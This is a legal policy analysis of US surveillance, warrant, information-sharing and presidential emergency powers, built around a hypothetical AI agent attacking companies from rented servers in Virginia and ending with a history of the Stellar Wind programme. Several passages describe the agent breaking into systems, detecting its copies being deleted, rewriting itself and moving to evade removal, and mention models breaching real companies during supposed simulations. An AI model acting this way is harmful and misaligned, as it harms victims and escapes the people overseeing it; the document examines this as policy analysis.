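Subpoenas can now also obtain session times and temporary network addresses, which the USA PATRIOT Act added, according to the Justice Department's *Field Guidance on New Authorities*. Those records could show where the renter was connecting from, or at least the last machine he used to hide his location.

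A wiretap order is harder to get. Under the U.S. Code, a judge must find probable cause that an individual is committing a crime, that the tap will capture communications about it, and that other methods have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous. The crime must be on a list if the tap is for voice calls, but any federal felony is enough for data traffic. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the judge can extend it.

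Senior Justice Department officials can allow a wiretap to begin before a judge approves it if there is an immediate danger of death or serious injury, a conspiracy threatening national security, or a conspiracy characteristic of organised crime. Prosecutors must then apply for an order within 48 hours. A conspiracy takes at least two people, so one person using an AI agent to attack banks might not qualify. An AI agent that nobody directs would qualify only if it put people in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

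The emergency rule for metadata fits much better. It also has a 48-hour deadline, but it expressly covers an ongoing attack on a computer that amounts to a serious crime. Whoever was responsible, the FBI could therefore almost immediately start recording which machines the Virginia servers were contacting, and use the results to decide whose communications it needed to read.

All these powers depend on there being a crime, and a crime requires a human culprit. On the first day, a judge would probably infer that somebody was behind a program breaking into other companies' systems. That inference has been a little weaker since 2026, when models broke into real companies during tests that were supposed to be simulations.

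### Warrants to reach into many computers

A warrant traditionally covers only property in the court's own district, which makes it difficult to search for evidence spread across thousands of machines. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed a judge to issue a single warrant for remote access if someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location, or if investigators are pursuing an illegal attack that has damaged computers in five or more districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, although a judge can let them delay the notice.

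The FBI has used these warrants to delete malicious code as well as to copy evidence. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Many server owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained. In April, a federal court in Houston allowed the FBI to send a command through each of one group's web shells to make the server delete that shell. The FBI copied the web shells first. It did not fix the original flaws or look for other malicious programs, and it told most owners only afterwards.

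In December 2023, the FBI deleted malicious code from hundreds of hijacked US home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, were using to hide attacks on American infrastructure. It also blocked the routers' connection to the hackers. The FBI had tested the commands on the same types of router beforehand. Restarting a router removed the block and could leave it open to reinfection.

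The Justice Department announced a larger operation in September 2024. A Chinese company had built a network of more than 200,000 infected devices in the United States and other countries, including cameras and video recorders. The FBI took over the computers that controlled the network and used them to send disabling commands. The hackers tried to knock the FBI's systems offline during the operation, but failed.

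These operations are encouraging for the Virginia example because the FBI did not need to arrest or even name a suspect. They also took place on private machines inside the country, under a judge's supervision, without the NSA or Cyber Command breaking into them. Critics reasonably worry about the government altering people's computers without their knowledge, since a mistaken command could damage thousands of machines at once and the owners cannot object beforehand. The FBI reduced the risk by using narrow commands and testing them in advance.

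An AI agent would be harder to remove than the web shells, which stayed where the hackers had put them and responded to a known command. An agent might detect that its copies were disappearing, change its code and move. The FBI would need time to test commands against the changing code, and it might ask a judge for broader access than in 2021, perhaps including permission to search each machine for altered copies. A broader search would expose more of the owners' private files to the FBI.

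### The 2015 information-sharing law

Companies had long worried that exchanging information about cyberattacks would expose them to privacy or antitrust lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them monitor their own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and other people's systems with written consent. It also lets them share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government. An indicator might be a piece of malicious code, the address of a machine controlling an attack or a description of what the attackers stole.

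Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that companies rely on the Act to override conflicting federal rules, because it applies "notwithstanding any other" law, and to displace state laws. A company that follows the Act is protected from lawsuits over its monitoring and sharing, but it does not have to share anything. Although it may defend its own network, it may not break into someone else's, so the law firm could block the agent but could not enter the Virginia servers to delete it.

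Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software to do so. Federal agencies then run their own checks. The main weakness is that the company has to remove only what it knows about. If the agent was carrying stolen hospital records and companies were exchanging samples of its traffic every few seconds, patients' names in some samples might go unnoticed.

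Much of this information goes to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, which automatically distributes it to other parts of the government, including the Defense Department. The NSA is part of that department, so it could receive technical details from servers in Virginia that it had no right to collect itself. Senator Ron Wyden opposed the legislation in 2015 as "a surveillance bill by another name". That seems too strong for a voluntary scheme that mostly covers code and addresses, but he was right that it opened a domestic channel to the intelligence agencies.

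CISA 2015 lets agencies use shared information for cybersecurity, against threats of death or serious economic harm, and to investigate crimes such as fraud, identity theft and espionage. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) describes cybersecurity as the only permitted use, which is stricter than the Act.

The Act is in force, but its current extension runs only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). It lapsed in October 2025 and again briefly in early 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew it through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

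Another lapse of the Act would not make sharing illegal. When the Act first expired, Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* noted that companies can keep sharing without its liability protection. The Wiretap Act's exceptions would also still apply. But a company's lawyers might want to review each disclosure before it went out, and the agent could reach its next victim before they finished.

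### EINSTEIN and the "blind spot"

The government has much more freedom to monitor its own networks. CISA runs a set of sensors called EINSTEIN on connections between civilian federal agencies and the internet. The first version, from 2004, recorded which machines were communicating. The second compared traffic with the signatures of known attacks, and the third could block malicious traffic. The Justice Department concluded in 2009 that the second version was lawful, largely because federal employees agree to monitoring when they log on. Their consent also covers emails they receive from outsiders, since only one party to a communication has to consent.

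Congress gave EINSTEIN its own legal basis in the Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which also expires on 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* (2026). EINSTEIN would pick up traffic from the agent in Virginia only if the agent contacted a civilian federal agency, and would probably identify the agent only if someone had already written a signature for it.

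In 2020, EINSTEIN missed a Russian attack because it relied on signatures and had none for that attack. Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They controlled much of the operation from servers inside the United States, so the traffic looked ordinary and the NSA was not allowed to watch it.

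Nakasone and some members of Congress saw this as a blind spot that foreign spies were deliberately exploiting. The NSA might know who the hacker was and the hosting company could see his server, but no single organisation could combine the two pieces of information.

There is good evidence that the blind spot exists, but it gives weaker support for letting the NSA monitor domestic networks. The security company FireEye discovered the SolarWinds operation while investigating a theft of its own tools. The government had full legal authority to monitor the nine agencies' networks and still missed the intruders. CISA later told Senator Wyden that firewalls blocking the infected servers' outgoing connections would have neutralised the malicious code, though it did not think this was practical for every agency. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had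 criticised EINSTEIN's dependence on known signatures in 2016.

To find an unknown hacker on a rented server, the NSA would also have to examine the traffic of a great many innocent customers, because it would not know which server to watch. A tip is much less intrusive. If the NSA learned abroad that a spy was renting from a particular company, it could warn the company or the FBI, and they could look at one account.

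The US government mostly chose to strengthen civilian defences. Congress let CISA hunt for intruders on other agencies' networks without first asking their permission. In May 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to install software that looks for suspicious behaviour on individual machines, and to change contract terms that stopped suppliers from reporting attacks.

Cooperation has had some success since then. Wiley Rein credited the 2015 Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, and said the resulting information went to 80 other countries. But the hackers had been inside those companies for many months before anyone noticed. Companies and civilian agencies can fill the blind spot, but not necessarily quickly.

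### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the NSA a new role in June 2026, but it concerns AI models, not networks. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) requires several agencies to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Trump rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day period hours before he was due to sign it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

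Early access to a model might help in an AI emergency, because analysts who had already tested it could better predict what an agent using it would do next and might recognise its methods. Early access does not entitle the NSA to see what a developer's customers are doing or to inspect a server running the model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a related presidential memorandum directs the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres, which could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support.

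NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that this could mean using a model through a company's own service, running a version inside a government system, or getting access to test the security of classified networks. It also reported that the White House had told developers the testing programme would exclude open-weight models. This is a significant gap, because someone hiding an agent in Virginia would have good reason to use a model that no company could monitor or switch off.

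The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Participation is voluntary (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). The system collects reports of flaws, checks them and removes duplicates (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). If the agent was spreading through an unknown flaw, Gold Eagle might help companies fix it sooner. The privacy risk looks fairly small, since a report about a flaw does not usually need to include anyone's messages. Still, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data or who would run the system day to day (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported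 that experts thought the government had oversold Gold Eagle, but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

Most of the criticism of the order is about secrecy. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA would label models using a test that developers could neither see nor contest. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order for requiring no unclassified report to Congress and giving the Government Accountability Office no role. It also notes that the order does not mention privacy or civil liberties. The order does provide for protecting companies' confidential information and intellectual property.

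There is a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret, as Hickok acknowledged, because publishing it could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. There is also a case for involving the NSA. Defense One (2026) reported that Representative Jim Himes said in May it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools.

Neither argument explains why the voluntary framework should be secret too. An unclassified summary of its privacy rules would give adversaries very little help. The White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline but would not say what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not published the document on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The civilian alternative may also be getting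 less open. A letter from Senator Budd's office cited reports that officials had told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

### If the hosting company refuses

If the hosting company cooperates, the first day could go quite well. The company notices the attacks, copies the relevant records to protect its network and calls the FBI. The victims consent to monitoring, and other companies receive the agent's addresses and pieces of its code under the 2015 Act. All of this can happen without anyone knowing who owns the agent.

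The company might refuse because it feared lawsuits or bad publicity, or was working with the operator. The FBI would then need a subpoena for the renter's details, a warrant for the stored files and a wiretap order for the contents of live traffic, unless an emergency rule applied. It could ask a judge to forbid the company to tell the renter, but that might not help much if the company was a front. The FBI could meanwhile monitor the machines of victims who agreed, and the operators of neighbouring networks could watch for attacks on their own systems. This monitoring might show most of the places the agent had attacked, but not what it was doing inside the rented servers.

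A court order might not reveal everything. The traffic might be encrypted, and the keys might exist only in the memory of a machine that the operator could switch off. The company might also keep few logs, and an order cannot recover records the company never made.

Until someone reports a dangerous AI agent, the government may not have enough information to seek a warrant, which must specify where to search. Companies generally have no duty to check whether their customers are running such agents. If the hosting company is not checking and the victims have not noticed, the agent can spread while no government agency has lawful grounds to examine the servers it is running on.

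## Presidential emergency powers over networks

If a hosting company refuses to help and investigators lack the facts for a court order, the President may look to emergency powers. Congress has passed laws that let a president freeze foreigners' property, close communications facilities and demand information from companies. FISA's exclusivity rule requires a law that expressly authorizes the government to read private communications, and none of the main emergency laws does so. A president who wanted to read the traffic in Virginia without complying with FISA or the criminal wiretap law would have to claim that the Constitution allows it.

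### What declaring an emergency does

Calling something a national emergency has no legal effect on its own. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026, but this did not invoke any emergency powers, as the Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* pointed out.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President declares an emergency, publishes the declaration and names the statutes he intends to use. The declaration gives him only the powers in those statutes, subject to each statute's conditions. The Brennan Center has counted 150 such powers, most of which no president has ever used, according to KIOS's *President Trump is testing the limits of emergency powers* (2025). They cover matters such as military construction and environmental permits.

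The Act does not define an emergency, so an AI agent breaking into hundreds of companies would almost certainly qualify. A declaration lapses after a year, but the President can renew it any number of times. Congress can end it by passing a joint resolution, which the President can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency on the southern border, and he vetoed the resolution. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues for setting the trigger, scope and duration of such powers before an AI emergency happens. It is mostly about state governors, but its argument applies at least as well to presidents.

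### Sanctions against foreign threats

Presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 more than most emergency laws. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President can then block property and prohibit transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, and demand records of those transactions. Trump had invoked it 21 times by June 2025, according to an Associated Press count in ABC News' *The 911 presidency*.

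President Obama used IEEPA in 2015 to authorise sanctions on foreign hackers. In January 2021 Trump used it to order rules requiring American cloud companies to check their foreign customers' identities, which is close to what Paul Nakasone later asked for. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in 2024 but does not appear to have finalised them. Under such rules, the hosting company in Virginia might at least have a copy of whatever identification the renter showed.

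IEEPA bars the President from using it to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, any "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that transfers nothing of value. A federal judge relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when he blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. The exemption would protect the emails of the hosting company's other customers. The agent's own traffic is a harder case, because the government could argue that commands between machines are not "personal" and that stolen files have value.

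Even if the government won that argument, it could only block the traffic or demand records of transactions. IEEPA does not mention wiretaps, and the Supreme Court has been unwilling to read large powers into it. In February 2026 the Court held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to impose tariffs.

If the servers were in Virginia, the President would also need some basis for saying the threat came from abroad. Courts rarely question such a finding, so this would be much easier than showing probable cause to a FISA judge. The Treasury could then freeze the renter's payments and forbid the hosting company to serve him. That might stop the agent on those servers, but it would also warn the operator.

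### Closing or taking over communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President more direct control over networks. Under the U.S. Code, the President can close or take over radio stations after proclaiming almost any national emergency, but must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States" to use these powers over wire communications. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section's powers more broadly, as available in wartime or a national emergency. Traffic enters and leaves data centres mainly by cable, so the stricter condition for wires would normally apply in Virginia.

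After proclaiming a threat of war, the President can close any "facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment, or let a government department use or control it. Unlike FISA's wartime exception, this power does not require Congress to declare war. The government must compensate the owner for use or control. An owner who disputes the amount gets 75% of it and can sue for more. Disobeying an order is punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The powers over wire communication expire no later than six months after the war or threat ends.

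Whether a data centre counts as a wire facility is uncertain. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services incidental to transmission, which probably covers the building's routers and cables. Federal emergency planning rules (eCFR) define telecommunications resources to include private equipment and systems anywhere in the country. A server that stores files or runs an AI model is a less obvious fit. Some have nonetheless read section 706 as an internet "kill switch", and Gigafact noted that Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group had introduced a bill to amend it. No president appears to have used section 706 against the internet.

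History suggests that control of a network did not include a right to listen to it. During the First World War, the government took over the telephone and telegraph systems under a temporary law. During that time, Congress made it a crime to tap the lines without authority. U.S. Congress' *Powers of President* explained that the takeover power had lapsed by the Second World War, when Congress extended section 706 to wires. Section 706 does not mention interception. The section before it originally banned unauthorised interception of wire and radio messages, and in 1937 the Supreme Court applied that ban to federal agents.

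What the President could do in Virginia would depend heavily on who was responsible:

| Who is behind the agent | Sanctions under IEEPA | Closing the data centre's network under section 706 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government | Yes | Yes, if the President proclaims a threat of war |
| A foreign criminal gang | Yes | Only by stretching the meaning of "threat of war" |
| A US laboratory | No | Probably not |
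| Nobody | Only if the threat comes largely from abroad | Probably not |

### Demanding information from AI developers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work. Under the U.S. Code, the President may also demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act, even without a declared emergency or a foreign enemy. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. Responding to an AI agent that attacked hospitals or power companies could well fall within that definition.

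President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110, which he issued in 2023 and Trump later revoked. The order required developers to report on their training of powerful models, the results of safety tests and the models' weights, or internal settings. The Commerce Department planned to collect this information through a survey, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that Biden had stretched the Act beyond its text and historical purposes. The objection has some force because Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies, but the government can hardly plan how to use an industry without knowing what it can make.

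In the Virginia example, officials could ask developers which model the agent appeared to be using, how it had behaved in tests and whether a laboratory had lost track of an experiment. This might be the most useful emergency power on the first day, since an American laboratory would have to answer too. But the demand would need a real connection to the Defense Production Act, and a criminal investigation alone would not be enough.

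The power would not entitle officials to read customers' conversations with a model. Federal law on stored communications still applies to a developer that provides a communication or storage service to the public. The Fourth Amendment also limits inspections. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand first. A hosting company's customer list is much like a hotel register.

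Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act much more aggressively during the dispute over Claude in February 2026. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials told Anthropic they might use the Act to obtain its software without its agreement. According to Lawfare, Hegseth probably had in mind the power to compel companies to accept government orders, an enormous escalation from Biden's reporting rules. In an AI emergency, the government might use the same power to get computing capacity or a model that could analyse the agent's code, but that would not make it lawful to use either on private messages.

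In September, Congress extended the Act only until 11 December 2026. The Act preserves the power to require information for two years after that date, so a short lapse might not matter much. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also bar the President from using information gathered this way to obtain sensitive personal data. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0, according to the Congressional Research Service.

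### When isolating a machine means reading its traffic

Officials can close a whole data centre by ordering its owner to disconnect it, which does not require anyone to read its traffic. But this would also cut off every other customer, perhaps including a hospital. Officials would therefore want to isolate the AI agent and leave everything else running, which would require someone to distinguish the agent's traffic from the rest.

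At first, it might be enough to block the rented servers' addresses, which the hosting company already knows. If the agent had spread to other customers' machines, the company would have to look at who was connecting to whom. If the agent was hiding its commands in ordinary web traffic, the company might have to examine the content of innocent people's messages to find it.

The wording of the order would then matter a great deal. If officials told the company to disconnect the agent but left the method to the company, the company could probably rely on its own right to protect its network, at least while the agent was threatening that network. An order to copy suspicious messages and send them to the NSA would be surveillance, whatever the President called it.

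The hardest case is an automatic filter that the government supplies and the company has to install, which scans everything, blocks the agent and immediately deletes the rest. FISA and the Wiretap Act both cover acquisition by a device, and neither expressly requires a human to look, though a government lawyer could argue that nobody has acquired the deleted messages. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a wiretap lawsuit proceed over Google's automatic scanning of emails. The Fourth Amendment would probably apply too, since the company would be acting on government orders. Officials should get a court order for the filter and have it report as little as possible.

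The wiretap law lets the operator of a computer authorise monitoring of trespassers. A government department that took control of data centres under section 706 might claim to be the operator and give itself permission. That argument is probably weak, because section 706 does not expressly authorise surveillance and the renter still has a contract to use the servers. No published ruling appears to address the question.

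### The secret draft orders

Since the Eisenhower administration, the executive branch has kept draft emergency orders, called presidential emergency action documents, that a president could sign in a catastrophe such as a nuclear war. According to a New York Times report reproduced in Hot Air's *Documents shed light on secret U.S. plans for apocalyptic scenarios* (2022), administrations of both parties had neither published the modern versions nor shown them to Congress.

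Other government records give some idea of what the older drafts contained. According to the Brennan Center, these provided for detaining "dangerous persons", censoring the news and issuing a general warrant to search and seize people and property. A general warrant does not identify a particular place or suspect. Abolishing such warrants was one of the main purposes of the Fourth Amendment, and a president cannot make them legal by signing a draft.

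Much less is known about recent drafts. The Clinton Library (2025) lists a file on legal authorities for Y2K, the widespread computer failure many people feared would happen on 1 January 2000. After the attacks of 2001, officials in the George W. Bush administration revised the drafts, and the Times reported that they focused partly on the power to take over or shut down communications networks. The George W. Bush Library's *Binder* (2022) lists withheld executive orders, a proclamation, and a message to Congress with a joint resolution. The resolution suggests that at least one plan depended on Congress's agreement.

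The Brennan Center concluded that some of the most disturbing Cold War features of the President's draft emergency orders had survived until at least 2008, although the library withheld almost all the substance. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a draft order for an AI emergency exists. A prepared order would let the President act within minutes, and officials might follow it before anyone independent had checked whether it was legal.

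### Can a president override FISA?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that losing steel production would endanger American troops. Congress had not authorised the seizure and had rejected a similar power five years earlier. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

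Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that courts now treat as the main guide to presidential power. He described three situations:

1. The President acts with Congress's permission. His power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and whatever Congress can give him.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the answer may depend on events more than on theory.
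3. The President acts against the will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

Surveillance that violates FISA belongs in the third category of Jackson's test. Keith left open what a president could do about foreign powers when Congress had not legislated. Congress has since passed FISA, and the negotiators who settled its final text in 1978 cited Jackson's test.

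The argument for the President starts with his roles as commander in chief and in foreign affairs. The Supreme Court accepted in 1863 that a president must resist an attack without waiting for Congress, and he can't do that without knowing where it is coming from. Several appeals courts in the 1970s accepted warrantless wiretaps for foreign intelligence. In 2002 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review assumed that the President had this power and reasoned that FISA could not encroach on it. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for a president in Jackson's third category, in a case about passports and the status of Jerusalem. The Justice Department used the inherent-power argument to justify surveillance after 11 September 2001.

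Most of these arguments have good answers. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate and foreign commerce and over the rules for the armed forces, which together cover American networks and the NSA. In 1804 the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship without authorisation from Congress, even though he was following the President's instructions. The appeals court cases concerned wiretaps from before FISA, so they belong in Jackson's second category. The 2002 remark was unnecessary to the decision, because the court upheld the surveillance under FISA. The 2015 case was about recognising foreign governments, which the Court decided was a power for the President alone and which is very different from tapping a cable in Virginia.

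FISA also lets the Attorney General start surveillance before a judge approves it, so a president could not easily argue that Congress had left no way to act quickly. Congress has a much stronger case than the president, at least for surveillance inside the country. No published decision appears to have relied on the President's inherent power to uphold surveillance that FISA prohibited.

Jackson knew the opposing argument well from his time as Attorney General. In 1940, President Roosevelt secretly told him to allow wiretaps of suspected spies despite the Supreme Court's ruling three years earlier. Roosevelt thought the Court could not have meant its ruling to cover grave matters of national defence.

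A president can act on a weak legal argument before a court rejects it. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and told Trump he need not comply with it. The next day the White House made preserving records voluntary for its staff, according to American Oversight, a watchdog group that sued over the decision. In May a federal court granted the group's request for an emergency order. This dispute was public from early on, whereas a secret wiretap programme would not be.

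The hosting company might be a more immediate obstacle. The wiretap law protects companies from lawsuits if the Attorney General certifies in writing that no warrant is required and that the government has met all statutory requirements. An Attorney General relying on the president's inherent power to break FISA would find it difficult to certify the second point honestly. A careful company might refuse to help without a court order.

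If a foreign state were using the agent in Virginia to disable hospitals, the President's constitutional argument would be strongest, but he would have little need for it because the same evidence would probably support emergency surveillance under FISA. If an American criminal or laboratory were responsible, Keith and the criminal wiretap law would both weigh against his argument. If nobody knew who was responsible, he would be claiming a power over foreign attacks to find out whether the attack was foreign. The FBI would still have its criminal-law powers, most of which do not depend on who was responsible.

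## Surveillance after 11 September 2001

A president has already acted on the argument that he can override FISA. In October 2001 George W. Bush secretly told the NSA to intercept Americans' international calls and emails without going to the FISA Court, and to collect records of other calls and emails in bulk. By 2008 the FISA Court or Congress had approved some version of each kind of collection he ordered. A leak in 2013 led to the end of the part that affected the most Americans, but another part became Section 702.

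The fullest public account is *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the department's Office of the Inspector General. The office conducted about 80 interviews, but several of the most important people refused or did not reply. The full report stayed classified until The New York Times sued for it, as the office acknowledged in *DOJ OIG Announces the Release of a Partially Declassified Version*.

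### Stellar Wind

Shortly after the attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney asked George Tenet, the head of the CIA, whether the NSA could do more. Tenet passed the question to Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, who replied that the agency could do nothing more without new authority. Tenet then asked what it could do with that authority. Hayden told a White House meeting that FISA had not kept up with changes in telecommunications, and that metadata on communications to, from and within the United States would greatly improve the NSA's analysis. David Addington, Cheney's lawyer, drafted an order, and Bush signed it on 4 October.

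The programme, soon codenamed Stellar Wind, collected three kinds of information:

- the content of calls and emails, when there was probable cause to believe that one of the parties was involved in international terrorism;
- telephone metadata, meaning the numbers on each call and its date, time and length;
- email metadata, including the sender, the recipients and the time, but not the subject line.

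The NSA could collect metadata if one end of the communication was abroad or if neither party was known to be a US citizen.

Read literally, the first order also let the NSA intercept the content of wholly domestic communications. Hayden told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that he hadn't realised this until Addington pointed it out. He did not want the power because the NSA was a foreign intelligence agency, its equipment was not set up for domestic interception, and he would have demanded such strong evidence that he might as well have gone to the FISA Court. Addington removed the power from the next order. A Justice Department lawyer attributed Hayden's caution to the trouble the NSA had got into in the 1970s.

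Bush signed 43 of these orders, usually 30 to 45 days apart, and the last expired in February 2007. Before each renewal, the head of the CIA, or later the Director of National Intelligence, wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. A Justice Department lawyer advised whether the threat still made warrantless searches reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, and the Attorney General normally certified that the order was legal. Everyone involved in these reviews worked for the President. In every order, Bush found that an extraordinary emergency still existed.

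### One lawyer's opinion

Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first order on the day he learned of the programme. According to an aide, Ashcroft said someone had pushed the order in front of him and told him to sign it.

The Justice Department had no formal opinion on Stellar Wind until 2 November, when John Yoo, a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, finished one. He noted that secrecy and time pressure had prevented the usual review. Yoo accepted that the first order was "in tension with FISA", but argued that FISA would be unconstitutional if it restricted the President's power to protect national security. He also argued that Congress had never clearly said it wanted to restrict that power, so courts should read FISA to avoid the conflict.

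Yoo did not discuss FISA's exception for the first fifteen days after a declaration of war. This was a serious omission, because Congress would have had little reason to write a wartime exception unless it meant the rest of the Act to apply in wartime. In January 2009 the Justice Department disowned his claim that Congress had not clearly restricted the President, saying the reasoning for it was unconvincing.

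Almost nobody could have caught the mistake. For the first year and a half, the only Justice Department officials outside the FBI who knew about Stellar Wind were Ashcroft, Yoo and James Baker, who handled FISA applications and had come across signs of the programme by accident. Yoo's own boss did not know about it. The NSA's lawyers, who understood what the agency was collecting, could not see Yoo's opinions.

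White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales, who later became Attorney General, said that national security required the government to tell as few people as possible about the programme. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General was not persuaded, because the White House had brought in all the technical staff the programme needed. It argued that a few more lawyers would hardly have endangered the programme, and that a secret programme needed careful legal review more than a public one did.

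Most FISA Court judges were also unaware of Stellar Wind until January 2006. The government told the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, about the programme in January 2002. His successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, took over that May and insisted on keeping Stellar Wind information out of FISA applications.

### The hospital visit

Yoo left in May 2003. Patrick Philbin, who took over his work on the programme, and Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, thought Yoo's opinions were badly reasoned. In March 2004 they realised the opinions did not describe everything the NSA was doing. The government blacked out the details in the published report. A draft report by the NSA's own inspector general, which Edward Snowden later leaked, indicates that the main problem was the bulk collection of internet metadata.

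The current order was due to expire on 11 March, and Ashcroft was in intensive care after gallbladder surgery. His deputy, James Comey, who was exercising Ashcroft's powers, refused to certify a renewal. Cheney warned Comey that he was risking thousands of lives. Addington told Goldsmith that if he narrowed the programme he would have the blood of 100,000 Americans on his hands. NSA analysts came to the White House to describe their successes. Comey was unimpressed but willing to concede that the programme was valuable, because his objection was that part of it was illegal.

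On the evening of 10 March, Bush sent his chief of staff, Andrew Card, and Gonzales to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature. Comey heard they were coming and rushed there. FBI Director Robert Mueller ordered the agents guarding Ashcroft not to let anyone remove Comey from the room. Ashcroft, who was on morphine, explained his objections to the programme and complained that White House secrecy had stopped him from getting the advice he needed. He then said his view did not matter, because he was not the Attorney General, and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left without a signature.

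Bush renewed the programme the next day anyway, with Gonzales rather than the Attorney General certifying its legality. Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller prepared to resign, and Comey believed that Ashcroft and several others would have resigned too. On 12 March, Mueller told Bush that he could not be sure the FBI was acting legally on the basis of a presidential order alone. Bush asked him to work out a solution with Comey, and a week later signed the first changes to the programme. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought the threat of mass resignations was a significant reason for the changes. Gonzales denied this but declined to explain, citing executive privilege.

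Bulk collection of internet metadata stopped for a few months. The White House gave more lawyers access to the programme, and in May Goldsmith finished a new 108-page opinion to replace Yoo's. It relied mainly on the Authorization for Use of Military Force, the resolution Congress had passed three days after the attacks. FISA's drafters had expected Congress to use the fifteen days after a declaration of war to consider any changes to the law that the war required. Goldsmith argued that the resolution was such a change, because it let the President use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible, and this included spying on the enemy, as armies have always done.

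This argument was better than Yoo's, but still not very good. The resolution does not mention wiretaps. A few weeks after passing it, Congress amended FISA in the USA PATRIOT Act, which would have been odd if the President no longer had to follow FISA against al-Qaeda. In 2008 Congress ruled out similar arguments by requiring that any new exception to FISA's exclusivity rule expressly authorise surveillance.

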